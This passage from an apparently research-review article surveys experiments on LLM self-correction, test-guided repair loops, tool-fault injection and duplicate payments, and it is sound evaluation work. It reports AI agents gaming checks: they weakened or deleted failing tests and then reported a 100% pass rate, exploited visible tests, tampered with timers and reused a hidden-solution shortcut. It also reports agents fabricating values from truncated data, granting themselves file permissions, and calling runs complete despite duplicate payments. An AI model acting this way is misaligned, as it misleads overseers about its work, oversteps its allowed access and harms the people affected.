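| Second call | Right before | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 solves again after seeing Mistral's solution | 83.8% | 39.5% | 27.2% | 67.4% |
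| Mistral solves again after seeing Llama 3.2's solution | 34.6% | 80.4% | 5.8% | 85.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 chooses between two Llama 3.2 answers | 71.8% | 11.9% | 1.6% | 74.0% |

The first two rows use the same 500 arithmetic problems, and the third uses 1,319 school problems. Mistral became much more accurate after seeing a stronger model's work, while Llama 3.2 lost accuracy after seeing a weaker model's. So seeing a weaker model's work can be worse than no review.

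A low corruption rate may also reflect a tendency to keep the original answer, whether or not it is right. When Qwen 2.5 chose among four answers with the original listed first, it picked the original 79% of the time and changed only 1.7% of right answers to wrong ones. Shuffling the order raised the corruption rate to 8.4%, so the low rate came partly from a preference for whichever answer was listed first.

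When Llama 3.2 revised programs that already passed their tests, it broke 7.8% of them, which is the closest measurement of unaided review. At that rate, a model that gets 90% of its programs right would need to fix about 70% of the wrong ones to keep its accuracy from falling. According to *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), reasoning models are especially exposed to this problem because they already answer most questions correctly.

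Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently derived the same break-even condition for repeated revision. Their experiments included proprietary models, and according to Reitich they too found that revision both corrects and introduces errors. In the cases above, review helped Mistral when a stronger model supplied a solution, and it helped GPT-4 when an answer key was used to choose which answers to revise. Review made GPT-4's performance worse when the model reviewed its answers without help.

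*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that its strongest model, from DeepSeek, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%), a lower rate than GPT-3.5 (26.8%) or Claude 3 Haiku (29.1%). The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. The paper's explanation is that weaker models make more arithmetic slips, while stronger ones misunderstand the problem. Arithmetic accounted for 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, but the models classified their own errors.

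The same experiment found that GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10%. These figures are weak evidence of how well either model judges its own answers, because the test included only wrong ones. A model that called every answer incorrect would have scored 100%. For the same reason, the experiment could not measure how often reflection corrupts correct answers. Three rounds of reflection fixed over 60% of the weaker models' errors, so it remains unclear whether reflection would have raised their overall accuracy.

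### Whether an agent can tell when it has failed

If agents could judge their chances of success well, a harness could send only the doubtful cases for review and avoid much of the corruption that review causes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after a task. All the results showed overconfidence, and some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate.

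Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. This is surprising because an agent has more information after doing the work. One possible reason is that a finished run includes the agent's argument that it succeeded, which biases the reviewing model towards agreeing. Asking the model to find bugs instead of making a general assessment produced the best-calibrated estimates.

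A much smaller experiment found a similar problem in newer models. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average stated confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average of 67%. Five of the six models were no more likely to be right when they were more confident. The task used only three texts, chosen because their style was misleading, so the numbers don't carry over to other work. But they show why a team shouldn't use one confidence threshold for different models without testing it.

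### When a correct diagnosis doesn't change the action

An agent can also find a problem and then carry on regardless. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 97 tasks based on industrial quality control. It is named after a standard sequence of stages in that field: define, measure, analyse, improve and control. The benchmark tests whether an agent uses a result it has computed to decide what to do next, but it doesn't test a reflection loop.

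For example, an engineer who wants to know why parts vary in size must first check the gauge. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the measured variation, or can't distinguish at least five sizes, the later analysis is invalid. The agent has to run this check, then continue, change course or stop. Each case where it should change course or stop is paired with one at the same point in the work where the data pass the check, so an agent that always stops will fail the second case.

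Thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, took the right route in 92% of cases where they should have continued, but in only 19% of cases where they should have changed course or stopped. No model did better than 25% in the second group. Faulty calculations explain only some of these failures. In 272 of the cases that called for changing course or stopping, the agent reported the check correctly, but it still took the wrong route in 201 of them.

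The scoring is strict, because running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Peng and colleagues had quality-control experts read a sample of reports, and estimated from their judgements that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have changed course or stopped. This estimate is the better measure of harm when the agent only produces a report. The strict score is more relevant for an agent that issues payments, because the money has been sent even if the report doesn't mention it.

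Part of the trouble may be that agents treat stopping as failure. Peng and colleagues added an instruction saying that stopping for a justified reason counts as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to change course or stop rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on decisions to change course or stop. In a smaller follow-up, stating the rules for when an analysis is valid brought DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy on these decisions to 44%, compared with 19% under the instruction about stopping, and barely reduced its accuracy on decisions to continue. The same rules lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to continue by 42 points.

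The results also depend heavily on the task and its instructions. On 16 genetics tasks, three OpenAI models correctly made 62 of 72 decisions to stop when the instructions explained the required checks and their consequences. The 19% is therefore not a general rate at which agents ignore their own findings, but it shows that getting an agent to notice a problem may not be enough to make it act on it.

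### From one answer to many steps

Single-answer experiments are good at isolating causes. Tsui could move one error from the user's message to the model's reply and keep everything else the same, which would be difficult in a long run where each change affects what the agent does next. These experiments can also reveal problems early, with little effort. If a model often changes right answers to wrong ones when asked to check them, a developer has reason to doubt an agent built on it that reviews every message it sends.

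The rates from a mathematics test may be wrong for an agent in either direction. The test could underestimate the correction rate, because an agent sees new evidence as it works and the test provides none. It could also overestimate how much correction helps, because a corrected answer on the test is as good as one that was right from the start, while an agent may correct a mistake only after acting on it, for example by paying a refund.

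Labels also change during a run. An agent might write a wrong order number in its reasoning, save it to a file, and later read it back as a tool result. Chen and colleagues' findings suggest that the agent would be more likely to challenge the number at that point, unless the harness included an instruction to trust the file. Their tests covered only arithmetic and logic puzzles, with at most a turn or so between the error and the review, so they don't show what happens after fifty steps.

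The shop could still borrow DMAIC-Bench's paired design by giving its agent two identical refund requests, one for an order that the ledger shows as not yet refunded and one for an order already refunded. The agent should check the ledger in both cases but pay the refund only in the first.

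## Experiments in which tests or other checks guide the revision

A failed check can give a model information that it could not get by rereading its own work. Suppose a script compares the agent's refund with the order and returns "expected 42.00, paid 47.00". This output shows that the refund is 5.00 too high, and the agent may connect the excess to the 5.00 shipping charge. Most experiments with this kind of feedback involve programming, because tests for programs are easy to run.

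In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) measure the value of feedback in bits. If a fault is equally likely to be in any of 32 lines, finding it takes log₂ 32, or 5, bits. A pass-or-fail verdict supplies at most one bit and usually far less. A model that tries one of 1,000 equally likely edits and learns only that it failed has gained about 0.001 bits. An error message with the expected and actual output can supply more, and so can a trace, which records the values of the program's variables as it runs. These are upper limits, since a model may not be able to use everything in a long trace.

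A revision loop makes several attempts at a task, and extra attempts help even without feedback. A fair baseline therefore uses the same budget for fresh attempts. If the loop makes six model calls, the baseline should make six calls that each start from the task alone. Without this baseline, a study can measure the gain from the whole loop but not how much of it came from the feedback.

### Gains from one attempt to the next

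In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics*, Dixit (2026) tested an agent that edits and analyses photographs. Google's Gemini model planned a series of image operations, and a second copy of Gemini compared the result with the instruction and explained any failure. Over ten tasks with 200 images each, the success rate rose from about 62% on the first attempt to 70% by the second, 75% by the third and 79% by the fifth.

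The gains shrank partly because fewer failures were left, but later attempts also fixed a smaller share of them. The second attempt fixed about 21% of the remaining failures, the third 17%, and the fourth and fifth about 8% each. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second attempt alone would have raised the success rate to 86%. Dixit found that the planner often just reworded its failed plan.

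The 79% is uncertain. The same copy of Gemini guided the revisions and judged when they had succeeded, so any bad result it accepted counts as a success. Dixit also reports that the agent later corrected 25% to 33% of its initial failures, but a rise from 62% to 79% implies 45%. The experiment had no control in which the agent made fresh attempts, so five new plans might have done as well as the revisions.

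Rules written in code are a more reliable check. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tool-use tasks with an average of seven kinds of constraint each, such as a limit on tool calls or a required reply format. A program checked every step and returned a detailed explanation when a model broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, every other model corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones tested, and this experiment, too, did not compare correction with a fresh attempt.

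With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 34% of tasks when corrected violations were allowed, but only 15% without breaking any rule. GPT-5.2 scored 25% and 18%. The better model for a job therefore depends on whether a violation does harm before the agent corrects it. In CCTU, violations usually couldn't do harm because the program blocked forbidden calls before they ran. A shop that checks payments after sending them wouldn't have that protection. Even with detailed feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 sometimes changed correct parameters while fixing wrong ones.

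Reflection without a dedicated checker has a more mixed record. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain ReAct agent with one that also reviewed and revised its intermediate outputs. It ran each task five times on τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop.

| Model and domain | Average success, ReAct | Average success, with reflection | Solved in all five runs, ReAct | Solved in all five runs, with reflection |
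|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, shop | 43.5% | 42.9% | 20.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, airline | 24.4% | 28.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, shop | 38.0% | 26.7% | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, airline | 30.4% | 25.2% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, shop | 25.2% | 32.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, airline | 18.4% | 21.2% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, shop | 17.2% | 31.3% | 8.7% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, airline | 32.0% | 33.2% | 26.0% | 14.0% |

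Reflection raised average success in five of the eight comparisons, but it raised the share of tasks solved every time in only three. In the last row, reflection added about a point to the 4B model's average on airline tasks but nearly halved the share it solved in all five runs. The average alone would not have shown this drop. The models are fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger ones may behave differently.

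Saeidi and colleagues' method gives the agent targeted help, such as a reminder of the relevant policy. It beat generic reflection on average success in all eight cases. The researchers chose that help after analysing failures on the benchmark, which probably gave their method an advantage.

In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model list the datasets mentioned in up to 50 conference papers. They compared a fixed sequence of steps with agents that scored their results and retried weak ones. Reflection written by the model greatly changed the recorded process and lengthened the runs, but it increased the output only modestly. Each version ran once, and there was no complete answer key to check whether the extra records were correct.

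### Revision against fresh attempts

Adnan and Kuhn ran a control with fresh attempts. They first put four Qwen2.5 models through a loop of one draft and up to five repairs, with an error message after each failure. They then took the tasks on which the final program still gave a wrong answer. They retried each task with six fresh attempts, and separately with a new loop of up to six calls in which the feedback included a trace of the failed program.

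| Benchmark | Tasks the first loop failed | Solved by fresh attempts | Solved by a new loop with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 21 (52.5%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 (6.5%) | 22 (4.9%) |

Fresh attempts solved more than a fifth of the BigCodeBench tasks that the ordinary repair loop had failed to solve, perhaps because the loop had kept refining a bad first draft. But Adnan and Kuhn selected tasks on which repair had failed, so this result doesn't show that fresh attempts are better in general. Repair might also solve a good share of the tasks on which fresh attempts fail. The two right-hand columns give a fairer comparison, since both methods started over from scratch.

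On BigCodeBench, the advantage of traces was largest for the largest model. Fresh attempts solved 16% of the tasks that the 72B model had failed, and the loop with traces solved 27%. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again unless it gets new information. Traces also reduced the share of repairs that resubmitted the same code, from 28% to 8%.

LiveCodeBench consists of competition problems, and the difference there could be due to chance. Some of its tests are hidden, so the feedback was often only that a hidden test had failed. But traces gave almost no gain on the visible tests either, where 28.5% of the programs passed with traces and 27.8% without. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that models misunderstand competition problems more often, and that a trace of a program built on the wrong idea shows it working as written. They didn't label the failures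 by cause, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, a ledger check would help a refund agent that added up wrongly more than one that misread the policy.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, examined whether the content of the feedback matters. Two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, wrote tests meant to expose faulty solutions to programming problems. Over three rounds, each model received a history of which faults its earlier tests had caught. In a placebo version, the history looked the same, but the researchers had shuffled the faults among the tests.

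On 114 problems, real feedback scored 0.1 points higher than the placebo for one model and 0.5 points lower for the other. On another 138 problems, it scored 2.0 and 0.3 points higher for the two models, but these results are too uncertain to show whether real feedback has a useful benefit. The placebo reproduced most of the change that came from working in rounds, so a study without a placebo could easily attribute to feedback an effect that came from the prompt and the history.

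Feedback did better in *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 500 cases where changes to a Java program had broken its tests. Repeated attempts also helped, but revising with feedback from the previous attempt was more efficient, particularly in the first round of revision. This kind of task suits feedback because the error log often shows where the test broke, and the model can compare it with the recent change to the program.

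### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

A loop that stops when the tests pass can only be as reliable as the tests. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues measured the resulting errors by retrying models against the original HumanEval tests and then grading the accepted programs on HumanEval+, which adds many more tests. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests for that problem missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

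The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs failed the fuller tests. For many weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of retries could have raised them to that rate. The formula for imperfect checkers predicts this ceiling.

The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for the Code Llama models. As in the shop's mixed queue, hard problems made up a growing share of those still being retried. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown.

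Iyengar later found that tests catch a smaller share of a strong model's mistakes than of a weaker model's. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, because a strong model makes so few mistakes that most of its accepted programs can still be right. Adnan and Kuhn found false passes on competition problems too. In 27.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks that their first loop failed, the final program passed every visible test but failed a hidden one.

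### Loops that weaken the test

A loop can also pass a check by making the check easier. The risk is greatest when the model's job is to write or repair tests, because a failing test may be wrong or may have exposed a real fault. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) describes a tool that treats a failing test as wrong and has the model rewrite it until it passes or the retries run out. This makes sense when the program is known to work, but if the program has a bug, the model may rewrite the test to accept the faulty behavior.

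Li, Yu and Yuan (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, studied how repair affects the strength of tests. They removed the assertion (the line that states the expected result) from each of 500 Java tests and had models write a new one, with the current program assumed to be correct. They compared a single attempt with ChatAssert, an existing tool that revises the assertion after each failure. In one example, ChatAssert first required a count of connections to equal 1, then only to be above 0, and finally required only that the object managing the connections exist. The right repair was to count a different group of connections.

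Li and colleagues measured each test's strength by planting small faults in the programs and counting how many the test caught, as a percentage of the number caught by the original human-written test. The middle column of results covers only the tests on which every language-model method passed.

| Model and method | Tests that passed | Faults caught, same passing tests | Faults caught, all tests |
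|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, one attempt | 55.0% | 92.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, ChatAssert | 68.4% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, one attempt | 61.4% | 91.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ChatAssert | 73.2% | 86.3% | 61.6% |

ChatAssert produced more passing tests, but they were weaker on average. An assertion that is always true scored 40% to 42% on the same measure of strength, because some faults make a test fail before it reaches the assertion. Above that baseline, the loss of strength is about a tenth. ChatAssert still caught more faults in total, since a test that doesn't run properly catches none. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would overestimate the benefit.

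ChatAssert also uses different prompts and retrieved examples, so repair may not explain the whole difference. It also had a larger budget. With GPT-5-mini, the 500 tests cost $0.07 in single attempts and $3.13 with ChatAssert, which would have covered about 45 single attempts at each test. Fresh attempts might not have avoided the problem, though, because a loop that keeps the first assertion to pass will also favour easy ones. Li and colleagues did better by letting the model request values from the running program and then write the assertion once. With GPT-5-mini, 88.2% of the tests passed, the passing tests were slightly stronger than those from single attempts, and the cost was $0.87.

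An agent allowed to edit the whole test suite can also weaken or delete tests. In the case study *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent had to repair a test that required a value to equal 5. On its fourth try, it changed the test to accept almost any value other than zero or nothing. In another suite, it deleted a test it had failed to fix, and its final report gave a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests.

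A test can also be weak before any repair begins. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites research in which tests written from faulty code caught only about 14% of faults, down from 25%, because they encoded the faulty behaviour as correct.

The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends measuring repairs to a test's setup separately from changes to its expected result. It also suggests starting different repair methods from the same test and grading the results independently. A rising pass rate could mean that a test now runs properly or that it no longer checks anything.

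### Reward hacking over repeated attempts

Reward hacking means raising a measured score by exploiting a gap in the measure instead of doing the intended task. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR reported that leading models exploited visible tests, used cached answers and tampered with the timer on research-engineering tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the models that exploited test cases.

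A program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary mistake, so a false pass doesn't establish reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore looks for specific signs, such as copying values from the visible tests or always returning a fixed answer. It divides the number of programs with these signs by the number that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model too weak to pass any test would appear perfectly safe.

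*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) studied hacking over repeated attempts. Agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering earlier games, in an environment where they could find the hidden solution. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover this shortcut. Agents that had used it once almost always used it again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never used it in this set-up.

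The experiment used one game and only 20 runs per model, so it doesn't give a general rate. But it suggests that tests of single attempts can miss behaviour that appears only after an agent has failed a few times. Reflexion uses memory to carry useful lessons into later attempts, and memory can also carry a shortcut forward.

### Whether better checks restore the benefit

Some evidence supports one defense of loops, which is that these failures come from weak checks and stronger ones would solve the problem. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a system that translates program descriptions into the formal language Lean and repairs parts that fail, but can't replace a fixed set of test cases. On hard problems, the share it accepted rose from 22.1% without repair to 95.7% with it. The system's own checks decided what to accept, so the 95.7% isn't an independent measure of correctness.

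The record of repairs shows why keeping the tests unchanged matters. The repair process attributed 113 failures to faulty test cases, but a later analysis never found that the fault lay in any of the fixed tests. If the loop had been allowed to change those tests, it could have broken correct ones while trying to repair a fault that lay elsewhere.

*WebWorld* (2026) varied how strictly a system checked repairs to web pages before using them as training material. The gain from training was 4.8 points with the full check, 1.5 without the part that confirms a repair hasn't broken anything else, and 0.4 with no check. Because these results concern training, they may not carry over to an agent repairing its own work in use. The harder faults were often fixed only in the fourth to sixth rounds, which qualifies the usual pattern of diminishing returns.

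A harness can also guard against corruption by keeping the best version so far. *Testuary* (2026) does this for generated tests by rejecting any revision that fails, times out or lowers the score for the current phase. In one phase, the score is the number of planted faults the tests catch. This rule would block many of the weakened assertions in Li and colleagues' experiment, but not a loss of quality that the score doesn't measure.

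Hiding the tests prevents an agent from copying their expected values, but also limits what it can learn from them. On LiveCodeBench, where the loop received only a verdict from the hidden tests, revision did no better than fresh attempts. A hidden check can therefore make an accepted result more trustworthy without making revision more effective. The check becomes less useful if the loop keeps retrying until a solution passes, because the loop then selects for errors the check misses.

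Liang and colleagues avoided this by using different checks for selection and for grading. In an experiment separate from the one with the placebo, each model wrote up to three tests in one call, and a program added six more by altering them according to fixed rules. Liang and colleagues then chose among the tests using a single accepted program as the reference. By that measure, the added tests seemed to raise the share of faulty solutions caught on the 114 problems by 11.6 points for one model and 12.6 for the other. Once the choice was final, they ran the other accepted programs and removed every test on which these failed or disagreed, which cut the gains to 2.1 and 2.2 points. After this audit, fresh attempts at writing tests, allowed the same number of candidates, did 6 to 19 points better than the altered tests on these problems and on 142 others, though they used three model calls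 instead of one. The audit also removed some valid inputs. Based on two doctoral students' review of 300 removed inputs, Liang and colleagues estimate that about 94% were invalid and 4% were valid.

The shop could separate its checks in the same way. The agent might revise a refund against rules it can see, such as the price of the item and the limit on payments. The shop would then compare the refund with the order history once, before paying it. If that check fails, the refund should go to a person, because sending it back to the agent would make the final check part of the revision loop.

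## Experiments in which tools are made to fail

An agent can check a refund only if its tools accurately report what happened. In everyday use, tools time out, refuse access or return incomplete data, but too rarely for an ordinary test to include many cases. Fault injection means making a tool fail on purpose, in a known way, to see how the agent responds. Every agent gets the same fault at the same point, so their responses are easy to compare. The method can't measure how often tools will fail in everyday use.

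A transient fault clears by itself. If another program has locked the order database, the refund agent's lookup may work a few seconds later. Retrying doesn't fix a persistent fault, such as lacking permission to read the ledger, so the agent has to find another source or tell someone. Both kinds of fault usually produce an error message, but a tool can also return plausible data with a part missing. A lookup might list three of a customer's six orders in the usual format, with no sign that the list is incomplete.

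*When Tools Fail* (2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark with visible and hidden faults, each in a transient and a permanent form. Recovery rates were about 37% lower for hidden faults than for visible ones, because agents treated the corrupted results as correct.

### Wrong answers built on incomplete data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents report after a fault. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, has real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer and another route if a tool fails. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven across tasks. Of the nine types of fault, three (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) clear on half of retries. The other six, including denied permission, missing files and truncated data, never clear.

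Four agents each completed 525 runs with a fault, or 2,100 in all. A separate model compared each final answer with the known answer. It counted an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
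| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a ranking by success rate would hide the main difference between them. These rates apply only to runs with an injected fault. If 2% of the shop's requests had such a fault and the agent fabricated in 17.3% of those, 3 or 4 requests in 1,000 would end in a confident wrong answer.

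Truncated data led to fabrication most often, in 38.3% of runs. In one example, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue instead of 48,750. The true risk is probably higher than 38.3%, because 84 of the 307 runs with this fault had nothing to truncate. Denied permission led to fabrication in only 15.3% of runs and to an honest failure in 78.1%.

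Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. The fault type explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model 3.8%, so neither predicts a single run well. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence because it kept the task and the failing call the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable.

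The results for persistent faults seem to contradict the expectation that agents fabricate after several retries have failed and few steps remain.

| Retries of a call that returned an error | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

This table doesn't show that retrying makes an agent honest, because it counts only repeats of calls that visibly failed. A call that returns truncated data appears to succeed, so the runs most prone to fabrication fall mainly in the group with few retries. When permission was denied or a login failed, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however many times the agent retried. The low success rate after three retries is unsurprising, since repeating the call could never clear these faults and an agent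 that kept trying had usually failed to find the alternative route.

The table suggests that much fabrication starts when the agent first receives bad data, which Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion. When a tool returned truncated or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call more often would have helped.

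When agents did not reason before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Instructing agents never to invent values lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not help with truncated data, presumably because the agents did not detect that anything was missing.

### Adding a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can send the agent advice. Before the agent submits an answer, a program checks whether the answer's values appear in any tool result and recalculates simple totals. If the check fails, the agent may revise its answer once. In an early version, the monitoring model instead judged whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

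The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. It added 6.4 model calls per run on average, while the agent itself took 11 steps. Some of the gain may come from the monitor being a stronger model than the agent, since the experiment didn't test a monitor of equal strength. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer correct answers with the monitor, although it also fabricated less often.

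On truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor starts its review after an error, and it never acted in 224 of these 324 runs. The final check couldn't catch a total calculated from half the rows, because the rows and the arithmetic matched what the agent had received. A refund agent would need a separate count, such as the number of orders in the customer's account, to detect an incomplete list.

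The environment normally prevents agents from changing file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted this restriction for tasks with denied files, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. These successes count as recovery in the test, but a shop might have denied access to its ledger for a reason, and an agent that grants itself access could be more worrying than one that fails the task.

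None of the four agents was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the best models may fabricate less often than these rates suggest. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four, still fabricated in 27.2% of runs with truncated data.

### A refund paid twice

The errors so far led to wrong reports. When a tool changes something outside the agent, a misunderstood error can also lead to a wrong action. Suppose the refund agent asks the payment service to return 42.00 for the kettle. The service pays the customer, but its confirmation gets lost and the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent repeats the call, the customer receives 84.00. If it gives up, the customer may get nothing, because the agent would see the same timeout if the payment had never gone through.

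The second payment is a duplicate side effect. The agent can try to avoid it by checking the ledger before retrying. It can also send an idempotency key, a unique label for the intended payment, with each call. If a second call arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result without paying again.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested these two protections together in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the request was sent, and other faults made changes slow to appear or left them half finished. A plain agent retried directly, while a program around the other agent attached keys and checked the outcome before any retry.

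| Task and fault level | Task done, plain retry | Task done, check first | Duplicates, plain retry | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome message, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Welcome message, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Welcome message, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

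At the highest fault level, the plain agent finished the invoice task in 96% of runs and created duplicates in 76%. A benchmark that checked only whether the invoice existed would have given the agent an excellent score.

The experiment used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and each figure comes from 25 runs. The baseline was also weak, because the prompt told the plain agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate comparison on the welcome-message task, an agent that checked but never retried finished about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, while the full method finished about 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. The difference may be noise, but the comparison provides no evidence that retrying helped.

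### When the ledger can't settle the question

Stronger models often check whether an action took effect, even when no program forces them to. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models on simulated business tasks and instructed them to perform every action exactly once. A hidden record listed every action that took effect. In runs where a confirmation was lost after a timeout, the six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, created a duplicate 0.5% of the time. They usually looked up the result before doing anything else. Two weaker models created a duplicate in 18% of these runs.

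The same six models created duplicates in 56% of runs in which the original request was still in progress, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again. The rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%, because the agent received a normal confirmation and had no reason to check.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose the original payment never ran. To finish the task, the agent must send it again within some time T. Suppose instead that the payment is only delayed, and that payments appear in the ledger after a lag λ. If the delay is longer than T + λ, the agent sees the same things in both cases up to its second attempt. It therefore resends the payment in both cases, and in the delayed case the customer is paid twice.

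A known limit on the delay would remove the difficulty, because the agent could wait that long and then check. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds got every action done exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

Keys worked better. When Li changed the tools so that every action needing protection accepted a key, the agents supplied one in 98% of runs without further prompting, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents' own reports would not have revealed the duplicates, because agents called the task complete in 90% of the runs that had one.

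Letting agents check the result of an action could even do harm. When an action had no key, the strongest models duplicated it in about 30% of runs if they could look up the result, but in only 13% if they couldn't. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. The shop might therefore do better to send an uncertain payment to a person than to let the agent rely on a ledger that updates late.

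### Changed requests and restored checkpoints

A key prevents duplicates only if the retry uses the same key. In Li's experiment, the agent reused the original key in 432 repeated requests after a delayed action, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry.

Ordinary software usually resends a stored request, but a language model may write the request again. Wang and colleagues point out that the new version can differ in content and form, so a key derived from the original may not match it. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute their key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time window. If the model first gives the reason for a refund as "kettle broken" and later as "kettle arrived damaged", the two requests would produce different keys,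 and the payment service would treat the second as a new refund.

Checkpoints make duplicate payments more likely. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state, which the harness can restore after a crash so that the agent doesn't have to start again. Restoring it doesn't reverse a payment. If the harness saved the checkpoint just before a refund, the restored agent has no record of paying and will pay again.

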